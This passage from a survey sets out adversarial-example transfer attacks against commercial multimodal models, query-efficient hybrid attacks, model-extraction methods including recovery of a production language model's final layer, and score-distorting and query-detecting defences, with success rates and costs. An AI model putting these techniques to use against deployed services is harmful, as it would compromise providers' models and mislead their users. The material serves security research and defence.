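averaged over several encoders, where z stands for the features and x′ for the altered picture. As in the ensembles of 2016, a change that works on several encoders has a better chance of working on an unknown one.

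Three attacks build on this. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes PRAF-Attack, which matches features from the encoders' middle layers as well as the last, and begins with a coarse version of the photograph t. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, by Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), describes FRA-Attack, which removes fine-grained patterns from the gradient, on the theory that they are specific to the surrogate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), describes IAU-FOA, which matches groups of image patches and varies the brightness and colour balance as it runs, so that the result depends less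 on how a particular encoder handles light.

All three use 1,000 pairs of photographs and a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. The target model describes the altered picture and the photograph t in one sentence each, and a language model scores the attack by rating how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. The usual threshold for success is 0.5.

| Target model | PRAF-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
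| GPT-4o | 92.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 78.9% (Flash-Lite) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 81.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 74.4% (Sonnet) |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 75.6% |

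The clearest comparison between IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack is on GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues did not run PRAF-Attack, but both groups ran an older attack, MPCAttack, on that model and got almost the same result, 38.3% and 39.0%. The two set-ups therefore seem comparable, and IAU-FOA's lead of about six points is probably real.

Yuan and colleagues report that FRA-Attack beat another older attack, M-Attack-v2, by 10.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6. IAU-FOA beat M-Attack-v2 by 11.4 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6. FRA-Attack achieved its gains with three surrogates, all versions of CLIP, while the other two attacks each use five. However, Yuan and colleagues switched off part of M-Attack-v2 to make the comparison fair, which may have made M-Attack-v2 easier to beat.

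The choice of surrogates matters as much as the method. When Wang and colleagues added two encoders that were not versions of CLIP to an older attack, M-Attack, its success rate rose by 7 to 11 points on most open models but by 23 points on InternVL3-78B. One of the added encoders came from InternVL3-1B, a small model in the same family. A company that builds a closed model on a public encoder, or releases a small open version of it, may give attackers a much better surrogate.

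Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. GPT-5.4 resisted PRAF-Attack much better than GPT-4o did, while Claude 4.7 did worse than Claude 4.6. IAU-FOA's average success rate was 75.0% against the six commercial models in the main experiment and 66.7% against five recent models tested in August 2026. More than half of that drop comes from the mix of models, because three of the five belonged to the GPT-5.6 family and OpenAI's models were the most resistant in both sets of tests.

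The August figures are also cleaner, because the five recent models played no part in choosing the attack's settings. Jia and colleagues had chosen several of IAU-FOA's settings by testing them on the same six commercial models with 100 pairs of photographs, on which the attack averaged 85.5%. The attacker therefore got some feedback from those six targets, though not for each image separately.

Wang and colleagues needed only about 109 seconds per image on one data-centre graphics processor. The altered images also still work after ordinary handling, unlike the tiny test steps of NES and HopSkipJump. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average on the 100 pairs only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

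### How similar does the description have to be?

The success rates depend heavily on the threshold. Under the rating instructions, a score from 0.5 to 0.7 means that the descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or miss details, and only a score of 0.8 or above means that they are highly related. Wang and colleagues recalculated PRAF-Attack's results for stricter thresholds.

| Target model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
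|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% |

On GPT-5.4, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes a third of the successes, and at 0.9 only one in twenty is left. The threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict, since two honest descriptions of the same photograph can easily differ that much. But 0.5 is lenient, and suits an attacker who wants the model to report any dog in a photograph of skiers. The stricter thresholds on the right-hand side of the table are more relevant to an attacker who needs a particular detail, such as the wording on a sign. PRAF-Attack has trouble when the photograph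 t is mostly text.

Jia and colleagues count successes only at a similarity threshold of 0.5. IAU-FOA's average similarity on GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.509, just above it, so its 61.4% success rate would probably also fall steeply under a stricter threshold. In the searches on ImageNet classifiers, a targeted attack succeeded only if the classifier ranked the exact target label first. A 70% success rate on a multimodal model is therefore a weaker result than the same rate on an ImageNet classifier.

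### Letting a few queries choose

A pure transfer attack doesn't use the target's answers, which are the most useful thing the target offers. Hybrid attacks use the surrogate to generate candidate changes and a small number of queries to the target to choose between them.

By a rough calculation, an NES-style estimate for a 224 by 224 colour image needs about 60 random directions, or 120 queries, to reach a cosine of 0.02 with the true gradient. A downloaded surrogate network gives an equally good direction without querying the target, and gives a new one after every step. Liu and colleagues measured cosines from 0.01 to 0.04, and over that range the surrogate's gradient replaces about 30 to 480 queries per step.

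*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), whose lenient test on Google's service came up earlier, uses queries to adjust the weights of the surrogates in an ensemble. Liu and colleagues weighted all their surrogates equally. This hybrid attack makes an image with one set of weights, queries the target, shifts some weight from one surrogate to another and keeps the new weights if the target's scores improve. The attacker thereby learns which surrogates the target resembles. With ten surrogates, the attacker searches over ten weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. On ImageNet classifiers, the attack reached the chosen label more than 90% of the time with an average of about three queries per image, compared with a median of 2,859 for Square Attack. The comparison somewhat favors the hybrid attack, because public ImageNet networks served as both surrogates and targets.

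A surrogate can also guide the search when the target returns only labels. With 100 or 250 queries per image, the attack in *Hard-label Based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) had a success rate about five times that of earlier label-only attacks.

### An attack with a guarantee

Neither transfer attacks nor hybrids are guaranteed to work on a given image. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, March 2026) tries to provide a guarantee by proving that, under certain assumptions, its hybrid attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds.

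The attack trains a surrogate for one photograph at a time. From 10,000 random images, it takes the 299 closest to the photograph, asks the target for their labels and trains a small surrogate on these and the photograph itself. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Find an adversarial example for the surrogate by following its gradient.
2. Query the target with it, and stop if the target gives the same wrong label.
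3. Otherwise add the image and the target's label to the training set, and train the surrogate again.
4. Shrink the search region, so that the next image must lie closer to this one than this one lay to its predecessor.

If the first distance is 0.05 and each later one is at most half the one before, then after ten rounds successive images differ by less than 0.0001 in every pixel value. As long as the target keeps giving the correct label, the surrogate has to label the last failed image correctly and a new, almost identical image incorrectly. It cannot do this for long if its scores change only gradually as the image changes.

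The guarantee depends on two assumptions that Chistyakova and Pautov make about the surrogate. The first is that it gives every image in its training set the same label as the target, and scores that label above the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The second is that each round finds an adversarial example for the surrogate, even though the region keeps shrinking. An attacker can check both conditions during the attack because they concern a model the attacker has. But the attacker cannot know beforehand that the conditions will continue to hold.

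The theorem's assumptions cannot all hold for every model. If the target correctly labels every image within the perturbation budget, as a sufficiently robust model would, there is no adversarial example to find, so at least one assumption must fail at some point. The theorem therefore does not show that every black-box model is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov propose the method as a way to prove that a particular model is not robust, for example when a regulator wants to know. Finding an adversarial example proves this even without the theorem.

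## Can the secret parameters themselves be recovered?

A transfer attack can fail because the surrogate differs from the target. An attacker who recovered the target model would avoid this problem, and could run a white-box attack on any number of images without sending another query. Model extraction means using queries to recover a target model's parameters or a close copy of its behaviour.

### Three different goals

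The most ambitious goal is to recover the value of every parameter. Queries can never determine these values completely, because different parameters can produce the same outputs for every input. In many networks, doubling the weights that lead into a hidden unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged, and so does swapping two units. An attacker can therefore recover the parameters only up to changes that don't affect the outputs.

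An easier goal is a copy that gives the same answers as the target on nearly all inputs, including its mistakes, but can have quite different parameters. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, tested an extraction procedure that had some access to the target's internals. When they removed access to the weights during one step, the procedure got more of the signs wrong, but the finished copy still matched most of the target's predictions.

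A competitor may be satisfied with a copy that performs as well as the target, even if the two make mistakes on different inputs.

For an attacker who wants adversarial examples, a copy whose scores match the target's everywhere is about as useful as the exact parameters, because its gradients with respect to the input also match. A copy that matches the target only in accuracy is just another surrogate, and images made on a surrogate to get a chosen label often fail on the target.

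### Solving for a linear model

The simplest models offer almost no resistance. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, the type of model in the cat-and-dog example. As before, taking a logarithm recovers the weighted sum from the returned probability p. With two features, each answer is therefore a linear equation:

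w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = ln(p/(1 − p)).

There are three unknowns, so three queries are enough.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.076 | −2.5 | w₂ + b = −2.5 |

The secret parameters are therefore w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3 and b = 0.5. Any three points that do not lie on one line would have worked. With d features the attacker needs d + 1 queries, about half the 2d needed to measure a single gradient by raising and lowering each value in turn.

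Rounding does little to stop this. If the service returned only two decimals, the same three queries would give 1.95, −2.93 and 0.49. Rounding distorted the gradient estimates in the earlier example much more because those queries were only 0.01 away from the image. Here the equation is linear everywhere, so the attacker can place the queries far apart.

Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several public datasets and recovered each with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, recovering each model would have cost less than $0.10. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. On Amazon's service, they used 650 queries to extract a digit classifier that matched the original on every input tested. On BigML's, they recovered one decision tree with 1,150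 queries and another with 4,013.

An attacker can't recover a neural network's parameters by solving linear equations, but can train a copy to match the probabilities the network returns. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. When the services returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues still reached over 99% agreement for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

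Whether extraction is worthwhile depends on how often the attacker will use the copy. Tramèr and colleagues considered an attack that reconstructs faces from a face recogniser's training data. The attack takes about 20,600 queries per face when run directly against the recogniser. Copying the recogniser took 41,216 queries, about as many as attacking two faces directly, and the copy could then be used to reconstruct all 40 faces without further queries to the original. Similarly, extraction is less worthwhile for an attacker who wants a few adversarial examples than for one who wants thousands.

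### Reading weights from the kinks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to calculate a network's weights instead of fitting them. It works on networks whose hidden units use the ReLU function, max(z, 0), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A unit is off and outputs zero when z is negative, and is on and outputs z when z is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear function. Along a straight line through the input space, its output is therefore a series of straight segments, and a unit switches at each kink between them.

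The attacker finds a kink by comparing slopes at two points on a line and narrowing down where the slope changes. In a network with one hidden layer, the attacker then measures how sharply the output bends at the kink when input i changes:

f(x + δeᵢ) + f(x − δeᵢ) − 2f(x) = a · |wᵢ| · δ.

Here wᵢ is the weight from input i to the switching unit, and a is the weight from that unit to the output. The other units drop out because the three terms on the left add up to zero for any linear function.

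Suppose a unit has weights 3 and −1 and constant −1, and feeds into the output with weight 2. It switches at (0.5, 0.5), among other points. With δ = 0.01, the bend there is 0.06 for the first input and 0.02 for the second, so the first weight is three times the size of the second. When the attacker moves both inputs together, the bend is 0.04. It would have been 0.08 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs differ. The weights are therefore proportional to (3, −1) or to (−3, 1).

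The attacker still has to find the sign of the unit's weights, which determines the side of the kink on which the unit is active. Once the attacker has recovered the whole first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and recover the second layer in the same way.

On a network for handwritten digits with 128 hidden units and 100,480 parameters, the attack took less than an hour and about three million queries. It recovered every weight to within about a billionth. The same number of queries is enough for roughly 1,000 targeted Square Attacks on an ImageNet classifier, a far larger network. An attacker who wants only a few altered images therefore needs far fewer queries to search for them than to recover the parameters.

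### Deeper networks and labels only

In the 2020 attack, the time needed to work out the signs grew exponentially with the number of units, which ruled out large networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this obstacle and reported results for a network with 1.2 million parameters. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that its experiments assumed the absolute values of the weights were already known. The method for finding those values failed in practice beyond the third layer, partly because it mistook kinks from deeper layers for kinks from the layer under attack. After fixing this and other problems, Liu and colleagues recovered nearly all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each.

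If the service returns only a label, the attacker cannot see kinks in the scores but can look for bends in the boundary between two labels. This boundary consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a hidden unit switches. An extraction attack collects these bends because each one carries information about a unit's weights, whereas HopSkipJump ignores them and treats the boundary as nearly flat. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) applied this idea to a network with nearly a million parameters.

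That experiment was not a full attack either, because the step that finds the signs had access to the network's internals, according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). An outsider could in principle find the signs by walking along the boundary, starting at each of 100 to 1,000 bends per unit, but every walk needs many precise measurements.

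Ito and colleagues replaced the walks with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected. A unit's weights influence the direction of the boundary only where the unit is active, so over many bends, the angle between the boundary and the unit's weights varies more on the active side. With 50 bends per unit, the calculation gave the right sign for 506 of 510 units in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

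| Attack | Service returns | Hidden layers | Parameters | Used queries alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | exact output | 1 layer of 128 units | 100,480 | yes |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, 2023 | exact output | 8 layers of 256 | 1.2 million | no |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, 2024 | label | 4 layers, 832 units in all | nearly 1 million | no |
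| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025 | exact output | 8 layers of 8 | up to about 25,000 | yes |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | label | 4 or 6 layers of 16 | about 14,000 | yes |

The copies that Ito and colleagues made from labels alone agreed with their targets on over 98% of random noise inputs. Agreement on images of digits, which an attacker would care about, could be higher or lower.

Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can recover the architecture of small convolutional networks along with the weights. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from one small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The positions of the nonzero weights therefore give the patch size and the spacing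 between neighbouring patches, which are part of the architecture. On a network with two convolutional layers, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes, and recovering the architecture required no queries beyond those needed for the weights.

Commercial services are much harder targets than these laboratory networks. The attacks send inputs with many decimal places to a network that calculates with 64-bit precision, but saving an input as an ordinary image file would round off most of those decimals. Many current services also use language models that are transformers, which contain kinds of layers these networks lack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) deals with one component of a transformer, but its experiments directly control that component's inputs and read its outputs. A customer can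 do neither with a complete model, because other layers come before and after the component.

### One layer of a production language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did recover some parameters of commercial language models, by starting from the output. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates these scores as

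z = Wv,

where v is a list of internal values and W is a table of weights. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so z is very long, while v typically has only a few thousand entries. The number of entries in v is the model's hidden width.

Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the columns of W, which has as many columns as v has entries. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens. One prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third gives (2, 1, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus the second. If every further list is also a weighted sum of the first two, the hidden width is 2. For a real model, the attacker sends thousands of random prompts and looks for the point at which every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

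Rounding errors make the lists appear to vary in extra dimensions, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in how much each further dimension contributes. In tests on six models with public parameters, the estimated number of dimensions was within one of the correct value for five models. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

An attacker can use the same answers to recover W itself, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. For any invertible matrix G, a model with the last layer WG and the internal values G⁻¹v produces exactly the same scores as the original, so the attacker cannot tell the two apart from their answers.

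No commercial service returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could raise four tokens at a time into the top five, compare their log-probabilities with that of a fixed fifth token, and repeat this until they had reconstructed the full list. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have prevented this, because the attacker could still measure how much a token's score had to be raised before it became the model's first choice, though this took about 15 times as many queries.

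OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

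Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of ada and babbage, then deleted the data. They did not extract it from the other three models, to protect OpenAI's weights. They saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last one. The last layer alone does not give an attacker the gradient, which depends on every layer between the input and the output.

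OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, as one option, refusing queries that both adjust token scores and ask for log-probabilities, which they estimated would make the attack ten times as expensive.

### Training on the target's answers

Someone who wants a model that performs as well as the target can train a new model on the target's answers instead of recovering its parameters. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and call it distillation. Most companies that sell access to leading models forbid customers to distill them.

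In 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when CNN's article appeared.

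Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Tom's Hardware attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

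A later Anthropic report gives much higher numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists at least seven companies. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same period to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. In September, US agencies issued an advisory against six Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

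All the counts come from the company making the accusation, and they do not measure how much the copying helped. An Anthropic executive called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were. Some of the exchanges may not have been used for training. According to Infobae, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing customers' requests to Claude about 300,000 times in ten days and presenting the answers as its own model's.

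Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who objects that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies in Anthropic's later report. Distillation is common practice, but that does not settle whether these companies broke Anthropic's terms.

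A model trained in this way has its own parameters and possibly a different architecture. It can be very valuable to a competitor, but an attacker preparing adversarial examples can use it only as a surrogate.

### Routes that need no queries

An attacker who obtains the file containing the parameters does not need any of these methods. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. In January 2024, a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it.

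Hardware can also leak information. Programs on the same computer share its cache, a small, fast memory, and one program can sometimes infer what another is doing from the cache's response times. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov mention earlier work that copied models this way without queries, though much less precisely than their own attack. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, in which an attacker on the same server found the sizes of all the hidden layers.

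A chip's power consumption also gives information about the parameters, because it depends slightly on the numbers the chip is processing. The attacker records the power for many known inputs and checks which guess for a weight best fits the recordings. Earlier experiments did this with random weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) extends the attack to trained networks, which are harder to attack. In a convolutional layer, the chip multiplies the same weight by values from many parts of the image, so the attacker can choose the part that gives the clearest signal. In a fully connected layer, each weight meets only one input value, and the attack got many more bits wrong. The attack also requires access to the chip, which customers of an online service do not have.

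A company can encrypt the model inside its phone app, but the app has to decrypt the parameters to use them, and the phone's owner can try to read them from memory at that moment. Some cryptographic methods avoid this by keeping the data encrypted throughout the calculation. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point out that these methods do not hide what the model's outputs reveal, so attacks through queries still work.

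### How long the secrets have lasted

An attacker can quickly recover the parameters of a simple model on an online service. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a digit classifier from Amazon's service in 70 seconds, and they spent most of that time waiting for the service to respond.

The hidden widths of some language models have stayed secret for months or years. OpenAI had offered ada and babbage since 2020, and nobody outside the company had confirmed their widths before 2024. The delay probably had more to do with when researchers found the extraction method than with how hard it was to use, since recovering each width cost no more than $2. OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 on 6 November 2023, and the paper reporting the extraction of its width appeared the following March, so outside researchers learned the width within about four months. The paper left out the number at OpenAI's request.

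Every customer can observe a model's behaviour from the day it is released. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware.

No published attack has used queries to recover more than the last layer of a commercial large language model. When a model's full parameters have become public against a company's wishes, as with LLaMA, someone who already had the file passed it on.

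## Can the service detect or obstruct the search?

A search works only as long as the service keeps giving useful answers. The provider can return less information, distort the scores, look for series of queries that resemble a search, or make queries expensive. Each measure also affects honest customers, and several were much less effective against adaptive attacks than in their first tests.

### Returning less

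The simplest defense is for the service to round the scores it returns. This hides the effect of very small changes to the image, but Square Attack makes large changes, so it loses little effectiveness.

Returning only the label is a bigger obstacle. For targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, it seems to multiply the number of queries by at least seven, but untargeted attacks still need few queries. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr ran five label-only attacks on ResNet-50. The most efficient, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries to reduce the largest change to any pixel value to 0.031. Those queries would cost less than a dollar at Clarifai's 2018 price.

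Neither measure stops a transfer attack, which doesn't use the target's scores. Labels alone are also enough to train a surrogate.

Honest customers also lose reliable confidence scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) mentions medical applications, where a doctor may want to act only on confident predictions, and systems that recognise unfamiliar inputs by the small gap between the top two scores. A developer who filters content by score could no longer choose the threshold.

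### Distorting the scores

Some defences keep returning scores but make them less useful to a search. One such defence adds a little random noise to every image before classifying it. A search compares the scores of two nearly identical images, and the noise can easily change those scores more than the difference between the images does.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested noise as a defense on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Weak noise lowered Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 90%, and stronger noise lowered it to 79%. The noise also reduced the classifier's accuracy for all users, by 0.8 and 3.4 percentage points respectively. When the attacker sent each image 25 times and averaged the answers, the success rate rose to 97% under weak noise and 95% under stronger noise.

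Other defences reshape the scores so that progress looks like a setback. Many untargeted searches track the correct class's lead over the runner-up and keep any change that reduces it. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the possible leads into intervals and reverses the order within each one. Its simplest version reports a real lead L as

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where τ is the width of an interval and ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. If τ is 6, the service reports a lead of 5 as 1 and a lead of 4 as 2. An attacker who has cut the lead from 5 to 4 sees it rise and discards the change.

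The attacker can respond by switching direction whenever the search gets stuck, temporarily keeping changes that appear to be setbacks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested this in *Dashed Line Defense* on an ImageNet classifier protected by AAA. The classifier labelled 73.4% of the images correctly under the ordinary Square Attack, but only 22.2% when the attack switched direction. With a smoother version of AAA, designed to resist such reversals, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 36.8%. Dashtbani and colleagues used the same method against a CIFAR-10 classifier with the smoother version, and raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 81%.

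### Three defences from 2026

Dashed Line Defense, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, tries to mislead the search in both directions. It also divides the leads into intervals of width τ. If an interval starts at s and the real lead is s + r, the service reports one of two values:

s + hτ + (1 − h)r or s + hτ − hr.

The first value rises with the real lead, the second falls, and the defence alternates between them in narrow strips. With the published settings (τ = 6, h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide), the defence converts four neighbouring leads as follows.

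| Real lead | Reported lead |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | 5.37 |
| 5.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 5.23 |
| 4.8 | 0.36 |

When a search reaches an image with a real lead of 5.0, the service reports a lead of 0.30. Every better image in the interval looks worse, so the search makes no progress unless a single change removes the whole remaining lead. Switching direction doesn't help for long, because the rising formula then misleads the search.

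The top label never changes, but the confidence can change greatly. In a two-class model, a lead of 5.0 means 99% confidence and a lead of 0.30 means 57%. A customer could send two almost identical photographs and get 57% for one and over 99% for the other.

Fu and colleagues prove that if the initial lead is at least τ and every change to the image moves the lead only slightly, an ordinary search rarely succeeds against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. In their experiments, Square Attack still succeeded on 9% to 28% of the images, depending on the classifier, presumably because some of its changes are large or some images start with a lead below τ.

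Random Logit Scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies the network's raw scores by a new random number m for each query. If p₁ and p₂ are the confidence scores of two classes, the ratio p₁/p₂ becomes (p₁/p₂)^m. If the original confidence scores are 60% and 40%, the service would report about 55% for the top class when m is 0.5 and 98% when m is 10. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't drop.

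In the strongest version, m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000 and exceeds 10 in about 99% of queries. Most answers therefore give the top class a score close to 100%, which leaves the customer with little more than a label. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers grew from 2.7% to 4.5%. The increase is modest, but many CIFAR-10 images get scores near 100% even without a defence.

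The third defence comes from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. For every query, the service computes the real gradient and adjusts the scores so that the gradient an attacker would measure points in a different direction. The defence keeps the top label and aims to change the scores by no more than 0.5 in total. On ImageNet the average change was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for a milder version of Random Logit Scaling. The excess over 0.5 probably comes from rescaling the scores to add up to one. The extra calculation makes each query take about 15% longer.

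The shift in direction seems too small to explain how well Gradient Confusion works. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent direction averaged 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. An attacker who follows a direction 27 degrees off still makes 89% of the possible progress per step on a linear classifier. NES succeeds with individual estimates that are about 89 degrees off, though its errors vary from step to step and largely cancel. Abrupt jumps between the scores of neighbouring images may matter more than the angle.

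The table shows Square Attack's success rate against each defence, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attacks were untargeted. The last column gives the result of the most successful modified attack.

| Defence | Classifier | Query limit | No defence | With defence | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m up to 1,000 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100% | 43.1% | 75.7% |
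| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

The figures in the last column come from tests that were not equally demanding. Random Logit Scaling was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked, but not the value of m for each query. The attacker did best by averaging 25 answers per image, which works because a larger real lead also produces a larger lead on average. Against this attack, the defence still protected about a quarter of the images.

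The modified attack on Dashed Line Defense sometimes accepted an apparent setback to escape the traps. But the attack was weak even without the defence, succeeding on only 41.9% of the images, and the defence lowered that by less than three points. A better attack designed to escape the traps might succeed much more often.

Gradient Confusion has had the weakest test. The paper that introduced it tried two attacks built for other defences, one that averages ten answers and one that switches direction. Gradient Confusion gives the same answer every time, so averaging uses extra queries without adding information. Both attacks did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, and neither shows how well the defence would resist an attacker who had studied it.

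All three defences leave the top label unchanged, so they have no effect on attacks that use only labels. If the scores become too misleading, the attacker can ignore them and use only the labels. At best, these defences remove the attacker's advantage from seeing scores, while honest customers keep some of the information in them.

### Recognising a search by its queries

During a search, an attacker sends thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which few honest customers do. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and checks for such series. The detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses a neural network to convert each image into a short list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. It then compares each new query's list with the 50 most similar lists from the same account. If the average distance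 is too small, the service bans the account.

An attacker can disguise the queries, for example by rotating or cropping each image slightly. When these disguises were fairly strong, a neural network caught six to eight times as many attacks as a direct comparison of pixel values did.

*Blacklight* (2020) uses fingerprints instead. It rounds the pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, in steps of 50. It then cuts the list of values into overlapping windows and turns each window into a short code, called a hash. Identical windows get the same hash, but changing even one value produces an unrelated hash. The detector stores 50 hashes per image and rejects a query if about half of its hashes match those of an earlier image.

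Coarse rounding allows the detector to recognise near-duplicates. An NES probe changes a typical pixel value by only about a quarter of a unit on the 0–255 scale, so most values still round to the same number. Roughly four in five windows of 50 values stay exactly the same, whereas a different photograph would share hardly any windows with the original.

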